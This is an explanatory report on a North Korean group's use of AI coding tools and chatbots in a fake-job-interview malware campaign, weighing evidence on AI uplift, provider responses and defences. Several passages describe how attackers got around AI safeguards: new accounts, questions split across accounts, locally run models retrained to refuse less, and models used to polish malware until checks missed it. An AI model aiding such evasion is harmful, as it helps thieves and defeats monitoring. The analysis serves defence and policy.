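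Microsoft sells AI and security products, including Security Copilot, an AI product for security teams. Microsoft's conclusion that AI lowers barriers for attackers but also strengthens defenders suits both businesses. Its emphasis on human control is also convenient because it places responsibility on the hackers instead of the models, though these commercial interests don't make the company's observations wrong.

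### New techniques and new abilities

Much of the apparent conflict comes from two meanings of "new". AI can give a person an ability they did not have before, even if others have already used the techniques involved.

Suppose a member of team 8 who has never built a web page asks a model for one that displays what victims type. Attackers have had tools like this for many years, so OpenAI could examine the conversation and correctly report no novel capabilities, even though the member now has a tool they could not have made alone. A colleague who builds web pages for a living could make the same request and save an afternoon of work without gaining any new ability. The two conversations might look almost identical to OpenAI.

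Schneier describes this separation in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He argues that skill and ability meant the same thing for most of history, because people who could do something knew how to do it, and that computers changed this. The hackers who told the US Senate in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes needed real skill, even allowing for some bravado, but "script kiddies" attacked computers with tools that other people had written and that they barely understood. Schneier thinks AI is now widening the gap much faster.

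According to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, AI agents need to excel in only one of speed, scale, scope and sophistication to be useful. HexagonalRodent's attacks were not sophisticated, but the group could approach many developers. If working faster lets a small team run five front companies at once instead of one, the team is more capable even if it has no new techniques.

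Both views could therefore be right about different people in the group. An experienced developer might have used Cursor to save time, while a less experienced colleague used it to write programs they could not have written without it.

The example of script kiddies also suggests an explanation that does not involve AI. Script kiddies rely on tools that other people wrote, and HexagonalRodent's members may have done the same. Someone who could not write a password stealer could still send BeaverTail to Lena, the invented applicant, if another North Korean team had already written it. The members might then have had little skill, as the first view holds, and owed most of their success to their colleagues.

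### The facts in dispute

The views do conflict over what would have happened without AI. Several factual questions bear on that:

- **How well could the members program before they used AI?** If most were competent developers, AI mainly saved them time. If they could not have built or maintained their tools, it gave them new abilities.
- **Who wrote the malware that infected the 2,726 computers?** The case for uplift is much weaker if the group inherited working malware and used AI only for the loader and a few later additions.
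- **How much did the group use AI outside ChatGPT?** Limited use of one product is compatible with heavy use of another, and Cursor's records would be more informative here than OpenAI's.
- **How many victims came through the front companies?** AI seems to have helped a good deal with these, but the group preferred to contact developers directly. If nearly all infections began with a LinkedIn message, the websites and portraits made little difference.
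- **Did infections rise after the group adopted AI?** Answering this would take infection figures from before and after, and a date for when the members began using AI. Even then, a rise might have other causes, such as more staff or more developers looking for work.

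## The evidence on whether AI made the difference

Published evidence bears on three disputed questions: whether AI made the malware hard to detect, whether the campaign would have succeeded without AI, and whether AI gives attackers new skills or only lets them work faster. The answer is clearest for detection.

### Did AI make the malware hard to detect?

According to Hutchins, on the few work computers where EDR products at first missed the malware, alerts came much later, after the products' makers had added rules to flag any connection to the group's command-and-control servers. These rules detected the malware by where it sent data rather than by its behavior on the computer.

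EDR software records which programs start, which files they open and which other computers they contact, and raises an alarm when the pattern looks like an attack. Attacks are harder to detect this way on a developer's computer. If Lena, the invented applicant, had taken her coding test on a work laptop, she might already have been starting Node.js programs dozens of times a day, many of which read files and send data to a server, so one more would hardly stand out. The same program would look odd on an accountant's laptop, because most computers don't come with Node.js.

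For the same reason, few criminals write malware for Node.js or Python, and security products may monitor both poorly. The group's commercial obfuscator also made detection harder, because a rule that flagged its output would flag harmless software too. Hutchins calls this combination "accidental novelty", but he does not report testing whether it explains the missed alarms.

The features that hid the malware seem neither to date from the group's use of AI nor to belong to the parts that AI wrote, which suggests that AI was not responsible for hiding it. BeaverTail, which several North Korean groups use, already ran on Node.js in May 2023, so HexagonalRodent probably inherited the choice of language. The obfuscator is an ordinary commercial product that can be used without an AI model.

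The malware also seems to have run on company computers before the attacks that Hutchins describes. Recorded Future's *PurpleBravo's Targeting of the IT Software Supply Chain* (2026) identified 20 organisations that the wider Contagious Interview campaign may have hit between August 2024 and September 2025. In several cases, a job applicant had probably run the malicious code on their employer's device. Those organisations may have had weak security software or none, so these cases do not prove that EDR products were already missing the malware.

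AI could have played a part in two other places. One is the loader, which AI probably helped to write. The loader runs first, so it is the first part that could be detected. But Hutchins does not credit it with avoiding detection, and the comments and emojis that point to AI do not change what a program does.

AI may also have made a difference when the group used AI models to check its own coding tests. If the answers helped the group hide its code, AI made the malware harder to find for applicants who checked the project before running it, which is a different problem from getting past EDR. Hutchins does not report whether later coding tests were harder to catch.

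Sapphire Sleet, another North Korean group, is a better candidate for AI-assisted evasion. According to IntelFusions, Microsoft thinks the group likely used AI in an August 2026 attack involving malware written in the programming language Rust. The malware built part of its code only after reaching the victim's computer, most likely to avoid detection, and was much better than the group's earlier tools. Hutchins counts Sapphire Sleet among the groups that carry out sophisticated attacks on exchanges, so the case fits the exception his theory makes for skilled developers. It provides little evidence about HexagonalRodent, whose techniques were familiar.

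A security company could fairly easily test whether AI helped the malware avoid detection. It could run a 2023 copy of BeaverTail and a 2026 copy on developers' computers with the same EDR products, then repeat the test with and without the loader that AI probably helped to write. If the products missed the old copy too, the group did not need AI to get past them. The company would have to use the early 2026 versions of the products, because their makers have since added rules for this campaign. Until somebody runs this test, the age of the malware and the use of an ordinary obfuscator are good reasons to think that AI had little or no part in the malware going undetected.

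### Would the campaign have succeeded without AI?

Similar campaigns with little or no AI should have reached far fewer people if AI made the difference, and about as many if it didn't.

The obvious comparison is with the earlier part of the Contagious Interview campaign. Recorded Future found 3,136 internet addresses linked to likely targets between August 2024 and September 2025, mostly in South Asia and North America.

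The scheme at that time closely resembled HexagonalRodent's. In March 2025 Recorded Future identified four fake LinkedIn profiles of supposed developers and recruiters from Odessa, Ukraine, that were used to approach people in South Asia. One supposed recruiter sent a developer a document about an invented cryptocurrency exchange, which described the project, the vacancy and an upcoming practical interview. The hackers kept BeaverTail in code projects that they passed off as work for invented companies like this one.

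So North Korean hackers were already reaching developers in this way, with the same malware, before the months for which Hutchins published wallet data. HexagonalRodent would very likely have infected some computers without AI, but it is much harder to say how many.

Comparing Recorded Future's count with the governments' doesn't show that AI had an effect, and it may not even show much growth. Recorded Future's count averages 224 addresses a month over 14 months. The governments' minimum of 30,000 infected devices for WaterPlum averages 3,750 a month over about eight months. The second rate is nearly seventeen times the first, and the apparent increase came just as the hackers were taking up AI.

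Recorded Future counted likely targets by the internet addresses in network traffic, and some of them may never have run the malware. The total could also be higher or lower than the number of computers involved, because one laptop may use several addresses and twenty developers in one office may share a single address.

The two counts also draw on different information. Recorded Future can only find traffic that it can observe, to servers it knows about. It identified 62 command-and-control servers for BeaverTail in those 14 months, and its count would leave out anyone whose data went to a server it had missed. The governments had police investigations and information from several companies. Better information alone would have raised the total, even if the hackers had infected the same number of people as before.

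Comparing the 3,136 addresses with HexagonalRodent's 2,726 infected computers is no better, because it sets a partial view of a whole campaign against one group's own records. The numbers are close, but that doesn't mean HexagonalRodent did almost as well as everyone else put together.

Even perfect counts would not provide a pre-AI baseline, because ChatGPT had been available for nearly two years by August 2024. The job market and the number of hackers may also have changed between the periods.

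A fairer test would use the same method for both periods. Recorded Future could count addresses in 2026 the way it did before, but someone would still need to establish when each group began using AI.

HexagonalRodent's database might allow a better comparison, because it divides the wallets between six teams. If OpenAI and Cursor could match the accounts they found to particular teams, Hutchins could compare teams that used AI heavily with teams that hardly used it, in the same months and with the same malware and job market. A gap between them would not prove that AI caused it, because the teams might also differ in experience, but it would be far better evidence than anything published so far.

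Cursor blocked one of the group's users, which offers another possible test. If that person's team infected fewer computers afterwards, the team probably depended on Cursor. An unchanged infection rate would be weaker evidence that it didn't, because a blocked user can open a new account or switch to another tool the same day.

### Does AI add skill, or only speed and volume?

If AI adds skill, beginners who have it should finish tasks that other beginners cannot. If it only adds speed, people should mostly finish the same tasks sooner, and experts should gain as much as anyone.

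*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. The research institute RAND ran the trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three "attack chains", each a series of tasks that add up to a complete attack on a practice system. Half could use leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, while the other half had no AI.

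AI made little measurable difference to completion rates. On the easiest chain, the rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with a technical background. But the effects on completion were generally not statistically significant, so chance could explain them. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and the technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either. The trial therefore weakly supports both views, with hints that beginners gained more on each measure.

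AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people some of the basics, or the motivation to carry on, rather than helping equally at every step. A new member of HexagonalRodent may have needed this kind of help, because someone who joins a team with working malware has to learn to use it rather than invent an attack.

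Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40 percent of those participants had to follow up three or more times.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, found a clearer benefit, partly because it measured how many steps people completed as well as whether they finished. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, either with code from mid-2025 AI models or with only the internet. Those with the code completed 0.88 more steps on average. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 1.71, so the true benefit could be slight or close to two steps.

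A separate task-by-task analysis found an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant, perhaps because there were only eight tasks. Weaker participants gained the most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without AI, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 percent of the gap to the top performers.

These results are compatible with RAND's, because a beginner can get one step further and still fail. A half-finished attack may be worth nothing to a lone attacker, but it may be worth more in a team, where a colleague can take over at the difficult point. HexagonalRodent worked in teams, so small gains for its weaker members could have mattered more than they would for the people in these trials, who worked alone.

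A competition on the training platform Hack The Box gave the opposite result for beginners. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without, which had 72 hours for 36 challenges. The AI teams completed significantly more of them. But *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams gained the most from AI, while less skilled ones had weaker results. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that chose it may have differed from the rest in other ways. RAND's trial therefore deserves more weight, even though it was much smaller.

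Research on cyber defense offers some support for the idea that AI adds skill. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) reports that people without expertise got significantly better at detecting intrusions when they worked with a language model, and that they felt they had learned a lot. But spotting an attack in a table of network data is a very different task from carrying one out.

Criminals' messages to one another are more direct evidence of how they use AI. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They found that AI had mostly replaced copying code, checking for errors and looking things up, largely for people who were already skilled. Beginners gained little from vibe coding compared with ready-made scripts. AI had made more difference to routine work such as running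 fake accounts and writing the first message to a victim.

This fits HexagonalRodent fairly well, since it had ready-made malware and needed to approach many strangers. But Hughes and colleagues left state hackers out of their study. Their explanation is partly that newcomers to criminal forums value company and belonging as much as knowledge, which limits the appeal of learning from a chatbot. That may not apply to state hackers, because a North Korean operator who has a manager and must show monthly results has other reasons to learn.

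None of the trials tested the work that HexagonalRodent did. Its victims ran the malware themselves, so the group rarely had to break into anything. It had to persuade developers in a foreign language, invent companies, keep its malware working and sort through stolen data. A closer trial would ask beginners, some with AI and some without, to do harmless versions of these jobs over several weeks, such as building a believable company website or a page that displays data from a hundred test computers. If most of those without AI never got a working page, that would be good evidence that AI adds skill in this kind of operation.

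### How quickly the trials went out of date

In April 2026, RAND's researchers returned to the same challenges with Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the original trial had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, and almost none solved the harder challenges.

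The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. If so, AI would increase users' ability as well as their speed, since they could not have produced the result without it.

There are two reasons for caution. The researchers ran the agent themselves, so the claim about novices is an inference, though a reasonable one given how simple the prompts were. The practice systems also had nobody defending them, and Sperisen and colleagues say future tests should include people who try to detect and stop the attack.

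AI models have also improved rapidly outside these challenges. The UK AI Security Institute estimates the length of the security tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length, at 80 percent reliability, was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models then exceeded that trend.

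HexagonalRodent collected its $12 million worth of wallet details between January and March 2026, in the period between RAND's two tests. At the institute's rate, the length of tasks that models could handle would have more than doubled between August 2025 and March 2026. The group also had Cursor, which, according to Hughes and colleagues, picks out the relevant parts of a project for the model to work on. Cursor was probably more useful to a programmer than the chatbots in the trial. RAND's first result therefore probably understates how much AI could help a beginner in the group, while its second may overstate it.

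### What Microsoft found in October 2026

Microsoft's October 2026 report ranks other North Korean groups by how far they have adopted AI, on a four-stage scale. IntelFusions reports that the top stage, "operationalized", means that a group uses AI throughout its work. Microsoft places TraderTraitor, Coral Sleet and the fraudulent IT workers it calls Jasper Sleet at that stage. Four other groups are at "accelerating" and one is at "expanding". No North Korean group remains at the experimental stage, "emerging".

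A high rank shows that a group uses AI a lot, but not how much it gains from it. A group might rank low and still gain a great deal if it uses AI only for one task that none of its members can do.

Microsoft concluded that people still direct these operations and that none is fully autonomous, which rules out AI running North Korea's thefts. It is still unclear whether AI gives the hackers skills they lack, because people can direct work they couldn't do themselves.

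The strongest evidence that AI increased hackers' output is a set of more than 100 PDF files that Onyx Sleet made in August and September 2026 to deceive people in South Korea. The files were filled with details about their intended targets. Microsoft thinks an AI platform was highly likely the source, because the group produced dozens of files at a time within minutes. The timing alone would not prove that, since an ordinary mail-merge program can fill in a template dozens of times in a minute, but a person or a model still had to come up with the details for each target. The files are also harder to block because the group can replace them so quickly.

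Microsoft's finding about Coral Sleet looks more like a new ability. Since April 2026 the group has had a system for planting malware in private code repositories, and Microsoft thinks it highly likely that the group built it with an AI development platform. Coral Sleet is the group in the ranking whose work most resembles HexagonalRodent's. There is no sign of whether Coral Sleet's programmers could have built the system without AI, or how long they would have taken.

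Since late October, Microsoft has also seen Onyx Sleet and another group, Pearl Sleet, using an open-source AI attack framework. Its AI agents carry out penetration tests, the simulated attacks that companies use to find their own weaknesses. RAND's second test suggests that agents of this general kind could let people attempt attacks beyond their own skill. But Microsoft published on 29 October, so it can have watched the two groups use the framework for only a few days. Microsoft took how quickly they adopted it as a sign that North Korea will use new AI tools as soon as they appear. IntelFusions reports no case in which the framework helped either group break into anything.

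### Suspected AI use in the Binance theft

The theft from Binance came on the day that Microsoft published its report. The suspicion that AI helped the thieves remains unconfirmed.

According to Constantin, security experts who think AI may be helping the hackers point to how complex and precise recent attacks have become. They think AI models may help the hackers find weaknesses and research and deceive their targets. This is plausible, but precision is poor evidence of AI in TraderTraitor's case, because the group was already studying individual employees and planting code that affected only one wallet when it robbed Bybit. Researchers who suspected AI in other recent attacks also mentioned face-to-face meetings with the targets, which people had to attend.

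Binance has since published its own account. Its investigators say the attack began in June 2026, when an engineer downloaded malware while trying to install a popular AI coding tool, according to Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*. The company lists fake recruitment interviews and "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques.

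That phrase means that the attackers abused an AI tool belonging to Binance. In the engineer's case, an AI product was the bait. Neither detail shows that the hackers used AI to plan the theft or write their malware.

The timing is slightly better evidence. Microsoft saw TraderTraitor posing as recruiters for an invented AI company between 8 and 12 June, and thinks the speed and range of that activity show the group was using AI. Binance dates the first break-in to the same month, and the attackers used fake interviews there too. If both companies are right, TraderTraitor was using AI for this kind of deception at about the time it began its attack on Binance. But Microsoft published its report too early to take account of the theft, and nobody has publicly linked the June recruiters to Binance's engineers.

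Binance also says it stopped 57 other North Korean attempts against it during 2026. That many attempts on one company could equally come from a group using AI to increase its volume or from a large and patient staff. Binance gives no figure for earlier years for comparison.

To confirm the suspicion, investigators would need something like the prompts that HexagonalRodent leaked, or records from an AI company. They may never find leaked prompts, because the attackers' tools erased many of their own traces. TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* reported in August 2026 that Kimsuky, another North Korean group, ran AI tools on its own machines to avoid monitoring. If TraderTraitor did the same, no AI company would have records of its requests.

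## What AI companies, governments and developers did in response

Hutchins told Cursor and OpenAI about HexagonalRodent's use of their products before he published his report, and he included their replies in it. Cursor replied within one business day. It blocked the user and the IP addresses involved, continued investigating, and contacted other AI model providers. Cursor's customers can choose models from several companies, so those providers may hold useful records.

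Blocking the IP addresses probably achieved little, because services that hide a user's location can supply a new address within minutes. Replacing a blocked account takes slightly more work, since it may require a new email address and payment method.

OpenAI said that when its safety systems detected "more overtly malicious intent", its models refused the request or steered the user towards safer answers. Some members of the group therefore seem to have made openly malicious requests. OpenAI did not say how many did, what they wanted, or whether it closed their accounts.

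Steering a user towards a safer answer can still give a thief what they need. If a member of the group asks how to break into a stolen wallet, the model might decline but explain how owners can recover a wallet when they have forgotten the password. The thief may be able to use the same method. Redirection works better when the safer answer leaves out something essential, as when someone asks for a finished password stealer and gets general advice on storing passwords safely.

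The chief executive of Anima, whose design platform hosted the website files of the fake company AI Health Chains, contacted Expel and helped investigate how the hackers had used the product. Hutchins does not report what they found. He does not blame Anima, because it could not have known whether a customer was designing a site for a real Web3 project or a front company.

### Why a request does not reveal its purpose

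A wallet's owner and a thief could both ask an AI model the same dual-use question, such as "I've forgotten the password to my wallet. How can I get back in?" The thief has no reason to mention the theft, so the model can't distinguish between them from the question alone.

Refusing everyone would hurt many owners to stop a few thieves. Even a good filter would stop far more owners than thieves. Suppose 100,000 people ask the question in a year and ten are thieves. A filter that catches nine of the thieves and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the owners would flag about 1,000 owners, so more than 99 percent of the people it stopped would be innocent. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever honest users greatly outnumber criminals.

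An account's history can help identify suspicious requests. Most people who forget a password ask about one wallet. A user who asks about dozens of wallets in a week, and then about securing rented servers, looks much more suspicious. But a business that recovers lost wallets for its customers could have a similar history. A team of hackers can also divide its questions between accounts so that each account looks ordinary.

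Expel had studied the group's malware and servers, so its report could give OpenAI evidence of what the people behind the accounts were doing elsewhere, which neither their questions nor their history contained. OpenAI could then look again at questions that had seemed harmless. It thanked Expel and said that such reports help bring abuse to light faster. However, an outside report depends on someone first catching the hackers by other means, and by then they may have used the answers for months.

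### Anthropic's bans and the limits of company controls

Contagious Interview hackers registered four Claude accounts in October 2024 but never sent a prompt from them. According to Hutchins, Anthropic already knew about the hackers and banned them in time, although the hackers abandoned two of the accounts themselves.

Banning users because of who they are, rather than what they ask, avoids the dual-use problem. It works only if the company can recognise them, for example from details they have used before, so hackers with a new identity and a new internet address may get through. A ban also doesn't stop them from going to a competitor. HexagonalRodent later used ChatGPT and Cursor, which shows that North Korean hackers could still get access to commercial AI.

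Hackers can also avoid commercial AI services by running models that some developers publish for anyone to download. The developer never sees the user's requests and has no account to close, and a skilled user can retrain the model to refuse less often. Kimsuky was already running AI tools on its own machines by August 2026.

Company controls can be worthwhile even if they only slow hackers down. A HexagonalRodent member who loses an account mid-project has to set up a replacement and may lose earlier conversations. Refusals also take up time, as they did for many participants in RAND's trial. These delays matter most to less skilled hackers, who may not know how to rephrase a request or run a model themselves. Running a large model also takes expensive hardware, and models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop are usually less capable.

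Commercial services also keep records that investigators can use. OpenAI could describe what the group had asked about because the conversations took place on its service. If the members had run a model on their own computers, Expel might have learned about it only from mistakes such as the prompts the group leaked.

Companies therefore face a difficult choice about when to ban an account. An immediate ban stops the hackers from getting help but alerts them that they have been noticed. If the company waits, it may find more accounts and warn other providers, but the hackers keep getting answers. Cursor's decision to block the user and keep investigating is a reasonable compromise, because it still has the records from before the block.

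None of the three companies has published figures showing whether its actions reduced infections. The controls probably made the group's work a little harder, but there is no evidence that they stopped the campaign.

### How applicants used AI to check coding tests

AI also helped applicants expose some of the group's fake recruiters. Hutchins found that the leading models could often detect the malware hidden in a coding test "with ease".

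A model is well suited to this job because it can read all of a project's files in a few minutes. Lena, the invented applicant, might have an evening to finish a project with hundreds of files, and she would probably read only the parts she needed to change. A model could check the rest and point out, for instance, that a program for displaying token prices also searches the computer for saved passwords. Lena doesn't need to know anything about malware to find that suspicious.

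Nobody has counted how many infections the applicants' public warnings prevented. The group still infected 2,726 computers, so many applicants either did not check their tests or missed the malware.

A model may also miss the malware. In the chess project that Cisco Talos studied, the malware was in an add-on package that developers had to download separately, so a model that read only the project's own files would not have seen it. Heavily disguised code is another problem, although the disguise is itself suspicious in a coding test, since a company that wants an applicant to fix its code has no good reason to make it unreadable.

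The hackers responded by using AI models to check their own tests. They have an advantage because they can change a test and recheck it until the model finds nothing, while the applicant usually sees only the final version. An applicant can reduce this advantage by using more than one model, since the hackers may not have tried them all.

These checks also pose a harder dual-use problem than the forgotten password. Lena and the hacker who wrote the test could each upload the project and ask whether it contains malware. Refusing to answer would leave Lena unprotected, but explaining exactly what the model found would show the hacker what to hide better. A provider might notice an account that keeps submitting slightly altered versions of the same malware, but security researchers do that too.

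If an applicant opens the project in an AI code editor so that a model can check it, accepting the editor's prompt to trust the author could start the malware before the check begins. It is safer to read the files on the website that hosts them or on an isolated machine. Microsoft tells security teams to look for attacks that start from Visual Studio Code or Cursor.

### Which step each protective measure stops

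Published advice covers most steps of the attack, but no single source covers them all. Mascellino describes the recommendations in the governments' September 2026 advisory on WaterPlum, the wider campaign that HexagonalRodent probably belongs to. Microsoft's advice is mainly for companies, but much of it also suits individuals. Tochigi Prefectural Police's *SNSでも情報漏えい対策* (2025), a Japanese police leaflet about leaks through social media, gives similar advice in response to TraderTraitor, which also used fake recruiters. Hutchins's findings support using hardware wallets, which neither Microsoft's advice nor Mascellino's account mentions.

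| Measure | Source | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the recruiter for a video call | Tochigi Prefectural Police | The first approach by a fake recruiter |
| Open unknown projects in the editor's Restricted Mode | September advisory, from Mascellino | Malware that starts when the folder opens |
| Check the code before running it | Microsoft, Tochigi Prefectural Police | Malware hidden in the program |
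| Run the test on an isolated machine | Microsoft, Tochigi Prefectural Police | Theft of wallets and passwords from the applicant's own computer |
| Keep coding tests off work computers | Microsoft, Tochigi Prefectural Police | Entry into an employer's network |
| Keep cryptocurrency in a hardware wallet | Hutchins's findings | Transfers of money by thieves who control the computer |

The Tochigi police consider recruiters suspicious if they refuse several times to appear on video. Recruiters who do appear may still be fake. In the operation that Indicator investigated, hired freelancers interviewed applicants on camera. AI also makes video calls less reliable. Greig reported that fraudulent IT workers applying for jobs had used face-swapping software in interviews, along with programs that spoke their typed words with Japanese pronunciation. Fake recruiters could use the same tools.

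An applicant can also ask the company, through its official website, whether the recruiter works there. This would expose someone impersonating a real company, but it wouldn't help against a front company, because the hackers would answer the message themselves.

A recruiter's behaviour after the first contact may reveal more. The police leaflet warns applicants about anyone who presses them to run code quickly, and recommends taking screenshots of the recruiter's profile and messages. Microsoft's warning signs include newly created accounts, shortened links to files, unusually complicated instructions for setting up a test, and requests to switch off security software. A real employer might do one of these things, but several together are a good reason to stop.

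Restricted Mode lets a developer read a project in Visual Studio Code without running its automatic tasks. The September advisory also recommends checking those tasks before allowing them. These precautions protect applicants from malware that starts when they open a test's folder, but not from the malicious code that HexagonalRodent also hid in the program itself, which can still execute when they run the test.

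Microsoft suggests that job applicants run coding tests on an isolated virtual machine that discards all changes when it closes. If the machine contains no wallets or saved passwords, malware that an applicant fails to notice has almost nothing to steal, and closing the machine deletes the malware.

She still has to avoid logging in to her real accounts there, because the malware may record what she types. She also shouldn't assume the project is safe if nothing happens during the test, because OtterCookie checks whether it is on a virtual machine. It might do nothing there, then steal her passwords if she later opens the same project on her laptop.

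Keeping coding tests off work computers protects employers' networks more than it protects applicants, who may still lose their own savings if they use a personal laptop instead. The advice makes most sense when combined with running the tests on an isolated machine.

An infection on a personal computer can also reach an employer later. According to Greig, hackers kept their access to victims' devices in the hope that the victims would get jobs at other technology companies. At least one blockchain company has confirmed that a version of this tactic led to a damaging theft. Even if HexagonalRodent does not do this, a new employer cannot know which group infected an employee's old laptop. The Tochigi police advise employees not to access work systems from unapproved computers, which would block this route.

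A hardware wallet can still help protect cryptocurrency after every other measure has failed, as long as the owner keeps the recovery phrase off the computer and checks each transfer. It does not protect browser passwords, exchange accounts or an employer's credentials.

### What employers can do

Microsoft advises companies to keep fewer secrets on developers' computers and to use credentials that expire quickly. Someone used fast-draft, the code editor add-on, to spread the group's malware, and Hutchins says the hackers may have found the credentials to publish it among those they had stolen. If so, a credential that expired after an hour might have been useless by the time they found it. But malware that stays on the computer can steal the next credential too, so short-lived credentials help only if someone removes the infection.

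Employers can also look for malware's behavior instead of relying on lists of known servers. Microsoft recommends looking for Node.js and Python programs that search widely for passwords and keys, read the clipboard or take screenshots. Few ordinary projects do all of these. This monitoring might have caught HexagonalRodent's malware on the work computers where EDR products at first missed it.

Some of these detections already existed. Microsoft's March 2026 advice lists alerts in its security products that mention BeaverTail and OtterCookie by name. Hutchins doesn't name the EDR products that missed the malware, so it is unclear whether Microsoft's was among them. Neither Microsoft nor Expel, which built its own detection, has published a test of how much of the group's malware its detections catch.

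If an employer suspects an infection, Microsoft recommends isolating the computer, replacing any credentials the attackers may have copied, and checking recent access to code repositories. A wallet's private key cannot be replaced, so the owner has to create a new wallet on a clean device and move the money there before the thieves take it.

According to Mascellino, the September advisory also urges companies to verify applicants' identities, limit contractors' access to source code and credentials, and consider the risk from subcontractors. A contractor the company has carefully checked may pass the work to someone else without telling it. Limiting access reduces the damage that a stolen password or a dishonest worker can do.

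### Job platforms and police

LinkedIn and other platforms can stop fake recruiters before they message applicants. In Reuters' *How North Korean hackers are using fake job offers to steal cryptocurrency* (2025), LinkedIn said it had already acted against the fake recruiter accounts Reuters had identified. Telegram said it removed scams wherever it found them. The trading company Robinhood, which the hackers had impersonated, said it had acted to disable web domains linked to the campaign.

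HexagonalRodent still preferred to find its targets on LinkedIn the following year, so these removals had not made the site too difficult to use. They may have prevented many approaches anyway, but outsiders don't see the fake recruiters that LinkedIn removes before they contact anyone.

Police have had more success against North Korea's helpers abroad, whom they can arrest, than against hackers in North Korea. Japanese investigators dismantled Japan's first known laptop farm and, Starks reported, had evidence that the group behind it moved several hundred million yen in cryptocurrency abroad. The FBI has uncovered dozens of laptop farms in the United States, according to Greig, and continues to prosecute the people who run them.

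Such arrests mostly disrupt the IT worker scheme, because a hacker who sends Lena an infected coding test doesn't need a laptop farm. But WaterPlum's hackers have used laptop farms too, so investigators can learn about one operation from the other.

### The July 2026 alert on IT workers

Seven weeks before the WaterPlum advisory, governments issued a separate warning about North Koreans who take remote jobs under false identities. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) published the *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), dated 31 July, on its website. The German Federal Foreign Office's press release of the same name lists eleven countries that issued the alert, including Japan, the United States, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

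The alert warns employers that they risk legal consequences as well as theft. A UN Security Council resolution requires member states to send home North Koreans who earn income in their countries, with limited exceptions. Paying a North Korean IT worker may break the law in countries including Japan, the United States and South Korea.

The alert tells employers to watch for applicants who refuse video meetings, charge unusually low rates or ask for payment in cryptocurrency. Another sign is an account that several people seem to share, for instance when different people answer at different times of day. Many honest freelancers also charge low rates or prefer cryptocurrency, so one sign alone proves little, and the alert advises employers to be more suspicious when several apply.

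Some of its advice to job platforms could also help them find fake recruiters. It recommends stricter identity checks and systems that flag unusual account details, such as several accounts using one identity document or internet address. A team running many recruiter profiles might leave the same traces, especially if it shares connections with IT workers.

One of the older warning signs in the alert is awkward or badly translated language in an applicant's profile. The alert adds that North Koreans may use language models to write convincing text, so a well-written profile is no longer much reassurance.

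The alert suggests that platforms require in-person interviews, which are harder to fake with software. But it also reports that North Korean workers increasingly use other people to attend interviews and even meet employers face to face. Employers therefore also need to check that the person they interviewed is the one doing the work.
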